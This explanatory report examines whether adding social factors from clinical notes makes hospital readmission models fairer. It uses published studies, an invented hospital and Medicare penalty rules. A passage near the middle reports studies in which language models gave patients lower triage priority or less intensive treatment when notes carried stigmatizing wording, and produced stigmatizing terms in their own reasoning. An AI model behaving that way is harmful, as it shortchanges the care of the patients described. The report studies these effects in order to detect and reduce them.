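*Fairness gaps in Machine learning models for hospitalization and emergency department visit* (2024) found significant differences in performance by sex, race and socioeconomic status among home-care patients with heart failure. The closest direct test is *Comparing the influence of social risk factors on machine learning model performance* (2025), in which Hobensack, Davoudi and colleagues predicted hospitalization and emergency visits for patients of one American home-care agency, with and without social factors from clinical notes, and compared the results by race and ethnicity. They describe the effect of the social factors as modest and conclude that fairness evaluation is important. The study supports using note-derived factors as a practical possibility, but it is not evidence that they make a model fairer.

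An earlier test shows how small the changes can be. *Do social determinants of health documented in clinical notes improve hospital prediction* (Hobensack, Davoudi and Topaz, 2023) used the same New York home-care records as Hobensack's study of documentation by race.

| Type of model | Precision, without and with social factors | Hospitalized patients missed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32%, 32% | 43%, 42% |
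| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 53%, 55% | 32%, 37% |
| AutoGluon (several models combined) | 45%, 44% | 40%, 38% |

After the team added the social factors, the best model missed more patients but its precision rose, so the extra misses probably came from a shift in its effective cutoff. The team also gave the models 5,000 keywords. If these came from the notes and went into the versions both with and without social factors, the version without them already had some social information, and the test would understate what the factors add.

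In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used social factors from notes to predict heart-failure readmission or death within six months at University of Florida Health. They built separate models for 1,417 patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly and 4,790 whose hearts pump weakly. With clinical data alone, AUROC was 0.586 in the first group and 0.637 in the second. Adding note factors changed these to 0.581 and 0.649, and then adding county statistics changed them to 0.603 and 0.641. They did not test whether any of these changes were larger than expected by chance.

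The models' false negative rates differed by race and ethnicity. Among patients whose hearts pumped normally, the rate for Black patients was 0.78 times the rate for White patients. Among those with weak pumping, the rate for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times the White rate. The study compares these ratios before and after attempts to correct them, but not with and without the social factors, so it doesn't show whether adding those factors helped. The first ratio also comes from a test set of only about 283 patients, a minority of whom had the outcome. Yeh and colleagues had no accuracy figures for the extracted factors either.

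Three other studies used area-level measures, meaning statistics for a patient's neighborhood or county. *Effects of neighborhood-level data on performance and algorithmic equity of a model* (2021), by Weissman and colleagues, added a neighborhood deprivation index to a readmission model for 1,316 heart-failure patients in Philadelphia. Without the index, the Brier score was 0.12 for White patients and 0.13 for others. Adding it did not significantly change performance or equity. This is fair evidence that the index adds little, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on fairness, because the sample was small and the Brier score averages over all patients, most of whom are far from the cutoff.

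Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, linked intensive care records from Boston to three public databases to predict death and readmission. County statistics did not improve prediction for patients in general, but some models became fairer or better calibrated for particular subgroups. The study tested 54 combinations of three tasks, three types of model and six patient populations, so a few gains would be expected by chance. The data were also coarse. One database supplied 1,327 variables, but Massachusetts has only 14 counties, so the variables can do little more than identify a patient's county. Yang and colleagues note that studies using data about individuals have generally reported better predictions than studies using community data.

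Li, Wang and Luo (2022) reported the clearest gain in fairness. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias*, the best of their five models for hospitalized heart-failure patients at first underdiagnosed women, Black patients and poorer patients. Adding 15 social measures, including two neighborhood deprivation indexes, made the models fairer. This supports the idea that social data can correct underestimated risk, but the result may not carry over to readmission. The models predicted death and length of stay, which a hospital can observe for everyone it admits, whereas readmission depends on whether a patient can get back to a hospital.

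### Two views of social factors in a model

Supporters of including social factors argue that a model without them underestimates the risk of people with hardships that clinical data don't capture, and so misses more patients in disadvantaged groups, where these hardships are more common. The study by Li, Wang and Luo fits this argument. *Social Determinants of Health Data Improve the Prediction of Cardiac Outcomes*, which studied heart problems in women with breast cancer, barely fits it. Social data raised the C-index, a measure similar to AUROC, from 0.74 to 0.75 for 765 Black patients and left it at 0.79 for 3,321 White patients. The intervals for the Black patients, 0.72 to 0.76 without social data and 0.73 to 0.78 with it, largely overlap.

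Critics answer that the model receives only a record of a patient's hardship, and the quality of that record differs between groups. The best-known evidence is a 2022 study of children with asthma by Juhn and colleagues, which Razzano (2026) summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. For the poorest quarter of children, the balanced error rate (the average of the false negative and false positive rates) was 1.35 times that of the other children. Records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones. The study did not test social factors as added inputs, and missing records may not explain the whole gap, but it shows that poorer patients can have both worse records and worse predictions.

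The Florida diabetes study by Huang and colleagues shows how missing social information could make a model's errors differ between groups. They extracted individual social factors from the notes of 10,192 patients and included "unknown" as a value. In their analysis of the most important inputs, unknown housing had the largest effect, and it lowered the predicted risk. If staff ask some groups about housing less often, such a model will more often give unstably housed patients in those groups a harmfully low predicted risk. Their linear model missed a smaller share of White patients than of Black or Hispanic patients, although they did not trace this to the housing input.

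Another worry is that social factors stand in for race. As Hobensack, Scharp and colleagues, in *Documentation of social determinants of health*, found, home-care staff mention social circumstances more often for minority patients, so a mention partly indicates race. The wording of notes may carry a similar signal. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* cites a study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having a negative description in their notes. However, leaving out the notes does not make a model blind to race, because models can learn race from vital signs alone, as Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?*

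A hospital can test whether a factor is only a proxy for race by checking whether, within each racial group, patients who have it recorded are readmitted more often than those who don't. A factor that predicts readmission only when the groups are pooled fails this test. Unstable housing passes in the invented hospital, where 25% of unstably housed patients and 15% of the others are readmitted in both groups.

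The two sides often assume models that err in different directions. Li, Wang and Luo began with a model that missed more Black patients, so adding hardship as a predictor made its errors more equal. The readmission models in Maryland and Florida missed fewer Black patients and wrongly flagged more of them. Adding a factor that is more common in Black patients would probably widen both gaps. In an audit that checked only for equality, this would count as harm, even if more people in need got help. A hospital has to know which way its own model errs before it can tell whether a change improves it.

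### The gap in the invented hospital

In the invented hospital, 80 unstably housed patients in group A and 50 in group B are readmitted within 30 days. The model has the housing input for 45 of the 80 and 16 of the 50, because some patients' notes don't mention their housing and the extraction misses some of the notes that do.

Suppose that, at the hospital's cutoff, the model flags 40% of returning patients with unstable housing when that information is missing from its inputs and 80% when it is included. An odds ratio of 1.85 is equivalent to about three points on LACE, so an increase this large is plausible.

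| Unstably housed patients who return | Group A (80) | Group B (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without the housing input | 48 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Missed with the housing input | 30 (38%) | 24 (48%) |

The model finds 18 more patients in group A and 6 more in group B, although the gap in false negative rates grows from zero to 10 percentage points. At a fixed cutoff, nobody in group B is worse off. But if the hospital can help only a fixed number of people, the newly flagged patients will displace others, including some in group B.

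An ordinary audit would not find this gap. Across all returning patients, including the stably housed, the false negative rate falls from 60% to about 58.5% in group A and 58.0% in group B. Group B appears to gain slightly more because unstably housed patients are 16% of its returning patients and 6% of group A's. Limiting the audit to patients whose notes mention unstable housing would not work either, because it would leave out the people the model misses. The hospital would have to interview patients to find them. Even with perfect interviews, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap after one year would run from about −7 to 28 points, and the hospital would need five or six years of patients to detect such a gap reliably.

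### Reweighting, separate cutoffs and better recording

Reweighting counts some patients more heavily in training, so that errors on them affect the model more. It can help when a group is too small to influence the model or when risk factors have different effects in that group. In the invented hospital, unstable housing has the same effect in both groups, but 34 of the 50 returning patients in B have the same housing value as thousands of stably housed people, so no weighting can separate them. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An's mixed results with reweighting by race are consistent with this limit.

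Other methods change the inputs, the training or the finished scores. The Disparate Impact Remover alters inputs so their values look more alike across groups while keeping each group's internal ranking. Adversarial debiasing penalizes the model during training when its predictions reveal a patient's group. Calibrated equalized odds adjusts the scores by group after training. Huang and colleagues used the Disparate Impact Remover to bring the ratio of Black to White false negative rates to 1.07, while AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Yeh and colleagues used it to raise their ratio from 0.78 to 0.87, and used adversarial debiasing to lower another ratio from 1.22 to 0.99, again with some loss of AUROC.

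These ratios don't show which patients benefited. Yeh and colleagues' 0.78 meant the model missed fewer Black than White patients, so the "improvement" to 0.87 could have come from finding more White patients or from missing more Black ones. In the invented hospital, a method could close the gap by discounting the housing input in group A until the model missed 38 of the 80 instead of 30. The false negative rates would then be equal at 48%, but the model would miss eight more people and no one would benefit.

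Setting a separate cutoff for each group is a more direct way to equalize error rates. Hu, Cordella and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for racial bias and social determinants of health*, predicted very high blood pressure in 164,041 Boston patients from social and demographic data. Black patients had 4.7 times the false positive rate of White patients and 0.58 times the false negative rate. Training a separate model for each race did not remove the difference, so they used separate cutoffs to equalize the false negative rates. Different base rates explain part of the difference in errors. By the study's counts, about 46% of Black patients and 29% of White patients had very high readings, so even a model whose flags were equally reliable for both groups would have had unequal error rates.

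To miss only 19 (38%) of group B's 50 unstably housed patients, the invented hospital would have to lower the cutoff for everyone in B. With an AUROC of 0.70, that would flag about 220 more patients, about 175 of whom would not return. It would also cut group B's overall false negative rate to about 44%, against 58.5% in A, replacing a hidden gap with a large visible one in the other direction. Treating patients differently by race or language may also be unlawful.

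Better recording addresses the cause of the difference in errors. If staff in the invented hospital recorded unstable housing for 70% of affected patients in group B, as they do in group A, the model would have this information for 28 of the 50 returning patients in B instead of 16.

| Fix | Missed in A (of 80) | Missed in B (of 50) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | |
| Discount the input in A | 38 | 24 | Eight more patients missed |
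| Lower the cutoff for B | 30 | 19 | About 220 more patients flagged in B, 175 needlessly |
| Record housing equally well | 30 | 19 | Staff time to find and write down 60 more cases |

Recording is the only fix in the table that finds more people in B without flagging large numbers who won't return. It is also the slowest fix, and giving everyone a questionnaire may not achieve it. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models in identifying patients* tested how well a questionnaire and a model based on health records identified emergency patients who would need social services within 30 days. Among patients with a need, the model missed 30% of White patients, 41% of Black patients and 64% of Hispanic patients, while the questionnaire missed 32%, 63% and 72%. The questionnaire did worse than the model for every group and much worse for Black patients, though the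 groups were small, with 203 Hispanic patients in all.

A hospital that relies on a form to close its documentation gap could therefore widen it. The hospital should compare the new records with interviews for each group, as in the first audit, and then retrain the model, because "unspecified" will no longer mean what it did in the old data.

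## Deciding what a high score leads to

Suppose adding Mr. R.'s housing and transportation to the model puts him among the 1,500 patients with the highest scores. The hospital can send a social worker to his bedside and book a ride to his cardiology visit. A nursing facility that sees the same score may turn him down, because a patient who soon goes back to the hospital costs it money and hurts its record. If the score is a false alarm, the social worker's visit was unnecessary, but he may have lost a bed at the nursing facility.

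### Who bears the cost of an error

| What staff do with a high score | Who is harmed when the model misses a patient | Who is harmed by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a home nurse, phone calls or a ride | The patient, who goes home without help | Hardly anyone, unless places are limited and someone else goes without |
| Keep the patient in the hospital longer | The patient, who goes home too early | The patient, who spends extra days exposed to infection, and whoever is waiting for the bed |
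| Send the score to a nursing facility that is choosing whom to admit | The facility, and the patient if it can't care for him | The patient, who loses a place where he would have done well |
| Put off a planned operation | The patient, who has surgery before he is ready for it | The patient, who waits in pain for no reason |
| Show a "high risk" or "unstable housing" label in the chart | The patient, whose problem later staff don't know about | The patient, whom later staff treat as having a problem he doesn't have |
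| Forecast beds and Medicare penalties | The hospital's budget | The hospital's budget |

The same error rates can therefore benefit a group in one use and harm it in another. In Florida, LACE missed a larger share of White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients. If a flag brings a home nurse, White patients who need one go without more often. If nursing facilities refused everyone LACE flagged, they would turn away 18 of every 100 Black patients who would have stayed out of the hospital, against 12 of every 100 White patients. A hospital that has approved a model for assigning home nurses needs a new audit before it uses the score for anything else.

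Choosing a cutoff also means choosing how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be a patient's probability of readmission, M the harm of missing a patient who returns and F the harm of a false alarm. Flagging the patient is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives:

Cutoff = 1 / (1 + M / F)

The cutoff is a 20% risk if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The usual LACE cutoff of 10 points corresponds to a risk of 12.2%, so a hospital that uses it is treating a miss as about seven times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is defensible when a high score leads to a phone call. Few people would defend it when a high score leads a nursing facility to refuse a patient, because it would mean that admitting someone who returns to the hospital is seven times as bad as refusing someone who would have done well.

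*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to emergency triage. The researchers asked a language model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation, then worked out which cost ratio best fitted the recommendations. A hospital could do the same with a product that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" if the hospital has its own estimate of each patient's probability of readmission.

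The cutoff also depends on how well the help works. Suppose a readmission costs 20 times as much as a home visit. If the visit always prevented the readmission, it would be worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 5%. If it prevented one readmission in five, the risk would have to be above 25%. Mr. R., whose LACE risk is 19.8%, would get a visit in the first case but not in the second. A hospital that has never measured how many readmissions its program prevents can't know which cutoff applies.

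### A model that would have helped the better-off

Data scientists at University of Chicago Medicine ran into this problem with a model that predicted length of stay. The hospital wanted to assign case managers to patients who could go home soon, to clear away whatever was delaying their discharge. Adding ZIP codes made the predictions more accurate. But patients from richer, mostly White neighborhoods tended to have shorter stays, so the case managers would have gone disproportionately to them. The team noticed this before the hospital used the model.

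The problem was the rule that gave case managers to patients with short predicted stays, not the prediction itself. Dropping the ZIP code would have removed only part of the effect, because insurance and other inputs carry some of the same information. Giving case managers to patients with *long* predicted stays would have reversed the effect, so that the ZIP code counted in favor of poorer patients. When a social input appears to harm a group, it is worth checking the rule before deleting the input.

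### Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital

One way to avoid harmful uses of a score is to produce a list of needs instead. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes how Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital does this. A generative AI engine reads the structured record and the notes, looks for needs in 22 social and behavioral domains, and matches them to services. Social workers review the assessments and matches before any recommendation reaches a patient. The engine can also help complete referral forms, of which the team has built about 20.

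With a system like this, Mr. R.'s social worker might see three findings (the eviction, the lack of a car and the lack of help with his pills), each with a suggested service and a half-completed form. This is more useful to her than a 33% risk of readmission and harder to misuse, though a nursing facility might still refuse a man facing eviction for fear that he will have nowhere to go afterward.

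Reviewing the engine's findings takes time. Suppose the invented hospital's engine looked for social needs in 22 domains, the average patient had needs in three of them, and the engine had 98% specificity in each of the other 19. It would produce 0.38 false findings per patient, or 3,800 a year, which is about 15 every working day. Social workers can remove these if they have time to read the evidence. They are much less likely to catch needs that the engine missed, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look. They may also start approving the list without much thought if it is usually right. The hospital could check for both problems by having social workers assess a random sample of patients before seeing the engine's findings.

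The San Francisco team is still developing a way to find out whether a referral led to a successful intervention. Until that works, the hospital can count needs found and forms sent, but will know much less about how many patients got a ride or kept their home.

The hospital's earlier work on heart failure shows why it should count these by race. According to *Bridge the Gap*, it is a safety-net hospital, meaning it treats many patients who have trouble getting care elsewhere, and 40% of its cardiology clinic patients have heart failure. It launched several quality improvement projects in which different professions worked together to treat them. Readmission rates fell for heart-failure patients overall, but African American men still had the highest rates.

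With that result, the racial gap could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown. If one group's rate fell from 30% to 27% and another's from 20% to 16%, both groups would be better off, but the gap would have grown from 10 percentage points to 11. A hospital that reports only the overall rate would miss this. A remaining gap also doesn't mean that a program failed, since the patients with the highest rates may have benefited too.

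### Whether action follows detection

Identifying a patient's social problem can help prevent readmission only if someone acts on it. Wallace, Bristol and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes*, tested a modest form of screening at a 528-bed academic hospital in Utah. Nurse case managers on five medical and surgical units asked patients 14 questions about needs such as food, housing and transportation, and about who could help them at home. If the nurse judged that a patient would not have adequate resources after discharge, a banner appeared in the patient's record and research staff messaged the attending physician.

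The study included 2,383 discharges from the year before screening began and 1,747 from the 17 months after. The readmission rate fell from 27% to 17%, but the mix of patients also changed. Surgical patients rose from 45% of the sample to 76%, and planned admissions rose from 27% to 38%. After adjustment for these and other differences, and for the existing trend, the odds ratio for readmission was 0.91 (95% interval 0.56 to 1.46). Patients also reported no improvement in how ready they felt to go home or how well they coped afterward.

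This is weak evidence that screening does nothing. From a starting rate of 27%, the interval runs from about 17% to 35%, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Case managers screened only 26% of patients in the second period, so any effect of screening would look about a quarter as large across the whole group. The study compared two periods, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than randomized groups. It also excluded patients with psychiatric diagnoses or cognitive impairment, who probably have more social needs than most patients.

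The study is more useful as evidence of why detecting social problems may not lead to action. Nobody tracked what the clinical team did after an alert, but the interviews suggest that the team often did little. Wallace and colleagues invited 51 physicians to interviews, and the 15 who agreed preferred to hear about social problems in conversations with case managers. Some felt torn about asking questions when they had no help to offer. One felt "vastly limited in what I can actually do" for patients without housing, insurance or food.

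Another physician thought he could probably skip the questions for a patient with a well-dressed relative and good private insurance. Judgments like this can create documentation gaps, and here they would leave less on record for better-off patients. Another result points in the opposite direction, as Black patients had 0.37 times the odds of White patients of having a conversation with their family documented, after adjustment. Only 80 patients in the study were Black, so the estimate is rough (0.17 to 0.83).

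Wallace and colleagues conclude that screening will have little effect unless hospitals also provide resources for patients and clinicians. That seems right to me as an account of how screening helps, and it implies that hospitals should arrange those resources before they start screening.

A hospital should find out how many rides, home visits and legal referrals it can provide before it decides how many patients to flag. If an extraction system finds 500 housing problems and the social worker can handle 50, the main result is a longer waiting list.

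### Stigmatizing language

A label in the chart can harm a patient even if no program acts on it, because later readers, now including language models, treat the patient differently. Stigmatizing language, such as "noncompliant" or "drug addict", casts doubt on patients, blames them or demeans them. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next, so several teams see them over the years.

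Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested the effect on emergency triage in a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the medical center's summary, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team took real records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. Three open-source language models then chose which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. With neutral records, the models chose correctly much more often than they would have by chance. The team then added one detail to a record and checked whether the choice changed.

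*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Mentioning frequent emergency visits changed a correct choice into a wrong one up to 9.4% of the time, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so up to 9.5% of the time, though results varied a lot between models. Adding race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

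The study's main strength is that it checked the choices against what happened to real patients, so a changed choice could count as an error. Stigmatizing versions did more damage than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but some of that difference may come from the facts rather than the wording, because some of the pairs also differ in content. For example, "17 visits in the past 12 months" contains a fact that "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" leaves out, and heroin use that day is medically different from maintenance therapy.

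The result on frequent visits matters most for a readmission model. Recent emergency visits add points to a patient's LACE score, which makes help more likely, but a triage model given a description of the same visits can assign the patient a lower priority. A hospital that writes "frequent ED user, high readmission risk" in the chart to get a patient a home nurse could therefore make that patient's next emergency visit more dangerous.

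Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They used invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and changed up to 21 phrases while keeping vital signs and laboratory results identical. In one example, which closely resembles Mr. R.'s case, a patient is "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy". In the neutral version, he could not take them consistently because of difficulties getting to the pharmacy.

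In one study, all nine models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended toward less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. One such sentence shifted the results, and more sentences shifted them further. Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had a much smaller effect. The scoring assumed that more treatment was better, which is not always true, and the main test ran with the models' reasoning switched off or at its minimum. More reasoning reduced the bias in the most affected models but did not remove it. Having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

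These results favor extracted inputs over models that read the whole note. A field reading "transportation: lacking" is the same whether the nurse described the problem sympathetically or put "trouble" in quotation marks to express doubt. But the extraction model could still take the quotation marks as a sign that the problem isn't real and answer "unspecified". A hospital can test for this by writing a neutral and a doubting version of each social fact in its test set and comparing recall between the two versions.

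Models also produce stigmatizing language of their own. In an August 2026 preprint, Yang, Gu and colleagues examined the intermediate reasoning of 107 models on 35 clinical tasks. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that stigmatizing terms appeared in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a single occurrence is presumably enough to count a combination. The rate of stigmatizing language was 2.35% for reasoning models and 1.70% for others. In about a fifth of the combinations, the models amplified the stigma in the original notes.

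Models with higher rates were also less accurate (a correlation of −0.304), but this doesn't show that the language caused the errors, since a weak model could easily produce both. Instructions in the prompt cut the rate by up to 92% without loss of accuracy, so they are worth adding if staff read the reasoning. The lower rate doesn't show that the decisions became fairer, and the weak results of rewriting in the study of invented patients are a reason to doubt that they did. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), at the therapy company BetterHelp, argue that in mental health, testing only the final answers can miss stigma in the reasoning. A hospital should therefore test both the reasoning and the final answers.

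A hospital's measured rate of stigmatizing language depends on how it counts. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such language in 42.8% to 59.1% of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, which concerns addiction care, drew a balanced test set of 4,144 notes from a pool of 288,130. If the researchers kept every stigmatizing note they found, fewer than 1% of the notes in the pool contained such language. A hospital can track its own rate over time with a fixed list of terms, but it shouldn't compare that rate with one from a different list.

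### Consent, access to notes and what patients disclose

Mr. R. told a nurse about his landlord because she asked how things were at home. He probably did not expect a program to turn the remark into a data field, use it to calculate a score and suggest sending his details to a housing agency. Patients accept that staff read their notes, but each of these steps is further removed from the conversation in which he made the remark.

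Asking every patient to consent to extraction can disadvantage those who refuse, because all their social fields are recorded as "unspecified". In the invented hospital, the model links that value to the lowest risk, so it would move an unstably housed patient who opted out down the list for help. The hospital can avoid this by scoring patients who opt out with a version of the model that has no social inputs.

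A workable compromise is to tell patients on admission that software reads their notes to find people who may need help, let them opt out, and ask for specific permission before sending anything to an outside organization. Asking permission matters most, because a landlord, an employer or a relative may eventually learn what a charity's referral form contains. The hospital should also decide in advance not to send social fields or scores to nursing facilities that are choosing whom to admit. A facility needs to know that Mr. R. takes water pills, but it can ask him directly about his social circumstances.

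Many patients can now read their notes online. This gives them a chance to correct mistakes, such as a homelessness label left over from 2019, and gives staff a reason to write more carefully. But a patient may be upset to find "no social support" in the record, and a violent partner who knows the patient's password can read what the patient told the nurse. A hospital that displays social details extracted from notes should show the sentence and date behind each one, offer an easy way to dispute it, and let patients keep particular entries off the website.

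The larger danger is that patients will say less. Those with the most to fear, for example from a landlord, an immigration officer or a child protection agency, would probably hold back first, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups. In the invented hospital, staff record unstable housing for 80 of the 200 affected patients in group B. If a quarter of those 80 stopped mentioning it, staff would record 60 and the extraction would find 48, or 24% of the affected patients instead of 32%. The extraction would still find 80% of the recorded cases, so testing its recall would not reveal the drop.

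Staff would detect a fall in disclosure only by comparing how often patients in each group disclose problems before and after the hospital announces the system. A fall concentrated in one group is a reason to change the notice or to stop using the most sensitive factors.

### Monitoring after launch

A model that passed every test before launch can become unfair later, as staff change how they write and the help runs short. The hospital should follow these figures for each group it compared in the original audit:

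1. How often notes mention each social factor, and how often the extraction finds it. A sudden change usually means a new template, a new AI scribe or a new screening form, not a change in patients' lives.
2. How often notes contain stigmatizing terms. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* offers a simple method, which New York's public hospitals used on notes from July 2022 to June 2023. Its authors searched for nine terms, such as "combative" and "unmotivated", after checking charts to remove terms that came from templates. They then compared patients by race, language, insurance and homelessness, among other characteristics.
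3. Whom the model flags, whom staff offer help, who accepts, and who receives it.
4. How often reviewers reject a finding or override a flag, and why. If social workers reject findings for one group twice as often, either the extraction or the reviewers may be treating that group differently.
5. How a sample of patients whom the model did not flag are doing 30 days later, which is the only one of these checks that can find people who needed care and stayed home.

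The third item needs the most attention because small losses at each step add up. Suppose the hypothetical hospital offers help to 90% of the unstably housed patients it finds in each group. The offers lead to help 60% of the time in group A but only 40% of the time in group B, perhaps because the housing agency has no interpreters.

| Unstably housed patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 320 | 200 |
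| Staff write it down | 224 | 80 |
| The extraction finds it | 179 | 64 |
| Staff offer help | 161 | 58 |
| Help arrives | 97 (30%) | 23 (12%) |

If the hospital reported only offers of help, staff would appear to treat both groups equally. Among patients who receive an offer, the gap in help received is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 after a full year. After one quarter the interval would be about −9 to 49, so the hospital should review these figures yearly and use the quarterly ones only to catch sudden failures. The hospital can fix this gap by providing an interpreter, but not by changing the model.

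The hospital should also repeat the tests on paired wordings whenever the language model changes, including through a vendor update. Jarrett and colleagues stress that bias varied by model, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

Retraining brings a less visible problem, because the program changes the outcomes the next model learns from. The invented hospital identifies 243 unstably housed patients, 25% of whom would be readmitted without help. Suppose all 243 get help and it prevents one readmission in five, so that 20% are readmitted. A model retrained on that year's data would estimate an odds ratio of about 1.38 for unstable housing, down from 1.85. It would rank these patients lower, so fewer would get help and their readmissions would rise again.

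To prevent this, the hospital has to record who received which help and when, and include that in the training data. The retrained model can then estimate each patient's risk without help, but only if some similar patients went without it. When there isn't enough help for everyone who needs it, the hospital can create that comparison fairly by choosing at random among patients whose scores are close to the cutoff, since their predicted risks are nearly the same. The random choice also lets the hospital test whether the help works.

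If the hospital trains its next extraction model on the findings that social workers approved, the new model will learn to miss the same things, because nobody reviewed what the first one failed to find. The hospital should label which values came from software and which from a person. It should also keep adding notes to the training data after annotators have read them in full, without seeing the software's answers.

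## Payment rules, anti-discrimination law and disclosure duties

Medicare's readmission penalty gives hospitals a financial reason to predict readmissions. If Medicare adjusted that penalty for social factors, hospitals would gain by recording more of them, whether or not the records were true. Anti-discrimination and privacy law limit what a hospital may do with a model that uses such factors. Some software developers must disclose whether a predictive tool uses social data, but that duty ends on December 28, 2026.

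### How Medicare calculates the penalty

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, COPD, coronary bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement. For each, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio, which is the readmission rate predicted from the hospital's own record divided by the rate expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. A ratio of 1.05 means 5% more readmissions than expected. RevCycleIntelligence's *Social Risk Adjustment Reduced HRRP Penalties for Safety-Net Hospitals* explains that the expected rate reflects patients' age, sex and other illnesses, but not their housing, income or transportation.

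CMS then compares each ratio with the median of a group of similar hospitals:

Penalty = M × sum of [share of payments × (ratio − peer median)]

The sum includes only conditions where the hospital's ratio is above the median. The share is the condition's part of the hospital's basic Medicare payments. M is a neutrality modifier, a number close to 1 that keeps Medicare's total payments constant. With M set to 1, the invented hospital's penalty could look like this:

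| Condition | Ratio | Peer median | Share of payments | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.05 | 1.01 | 8% | 0.32% |
| COPD | 1.03 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.12% |
| Pneumonia | 0.97 | 1.01 | 6% | 0 |
| Other three | At or below the median | | | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.44% |

The good result for pneumonia doesn't offset the poor one for heart failure. CMS takes the 0.44% off the basic payment for every Medicare discharge that year, including those of patients with broken hips. If those payments come to $60 million, the hospital loses $264,000. The Code of Federal Regulations caps the penalty at 3%, and few hospitals come near it. In fiscal year 2026, 70.1% of hospitals faced penalties below 1%, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

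Medicare's readmission penalties also lag behind the care they are based on. For fiscal year 2026, CMS calculated them from discharges between July 2021 and June 2024. From fiscal year 2027 it uses two years of discharges instead of three, but a hospital that starts arranging rides for patients today will still wait more than a year for any effect on its payments.

### Peer groups

Until fiscal year 2019, CMS compared every hospital with the national average. Congress then required it to compare hospitals with a similar share of "dual-eligible" patients, who have both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits. CMS sorts hospitals into five groups by that share. If the invented hospital's heart failure standard were 1.00 instead of its group's 1.01, that condition would cost it 0.40% instead of 0.32%. The law also requires total payments to stay the same, so lower penalties for some hospitals mean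 higher penalties for others.

Average penalties are now nearly equal, at 0.33% in fiscal year 2026 for hospitals with the highest share of dual-eligible patients and 0.35% for those with the lowest. These figures are weak evidence that patients fare equally well, because each group of hospitals is judged against its own standard. Karen Joynt Maddox, a cardiologist who has studied the program, told WashU Medicine that marked disparities in readmission related to social circumstances remain.

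Dual eligibility is also a crude measure of hardship. Mr. R. is two months behind on rent, but his record lists only Medicare, so he would not be counted as poor. Medicaid's income limits vary between states, so the same person can be dual-eligible in one state but not in another.

### The dispute over social adjustment

Joynt Maddox argues in Henry Ford Health's *Readmission Penalties and Safety Net Hospitals* (2019) that readmission penalties cost safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, millions of dollars a year and don't fairly reflect their performance. She wants CMS to account for social factors when it calculates a hospital's expected readmission rate. Opponents say this would excuse worse care for poor patients.

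The same readmission rates can fit both sides' explanations. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 heart failure patients. At hospital X, 80% of them are poor, and at hospital Y, 20% are. X readmits 22.8% of its patients and Y readmits 19.2%. One explanation is that care is equally good at both, and that 24% of poor patients and 18% of others return at either hospital. Another is that poverty makes no difference and X gives all its patients worse care.

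| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio without social adjustment | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Ratio with adjustment, if poverty causes the gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio with adjustment, if worse care causes the gap | 1.05 | 0.94 |

If poverty causes the gap in readmission rates, adjusting for it correctly removes X's penalty. But adjustment also improves X's ratio if worse care causes the gap. In that case, 22.1% of poor patients and 19.9% of others are readmitted across both hospitals, solely because most poor patients go to X. A formula that pools all patients wrongly attributes this difference to poverty and adjusts X's ratio for it.

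Comparing poor patients with others at the same hospital avoids this mistake and would leave X at 1.09. But it can't detect hospitals that treat poor patients worse than their other patients. If most hospitals rush poor patients through discharge, the formula will count the extra readmissions as a normal result of poverty.

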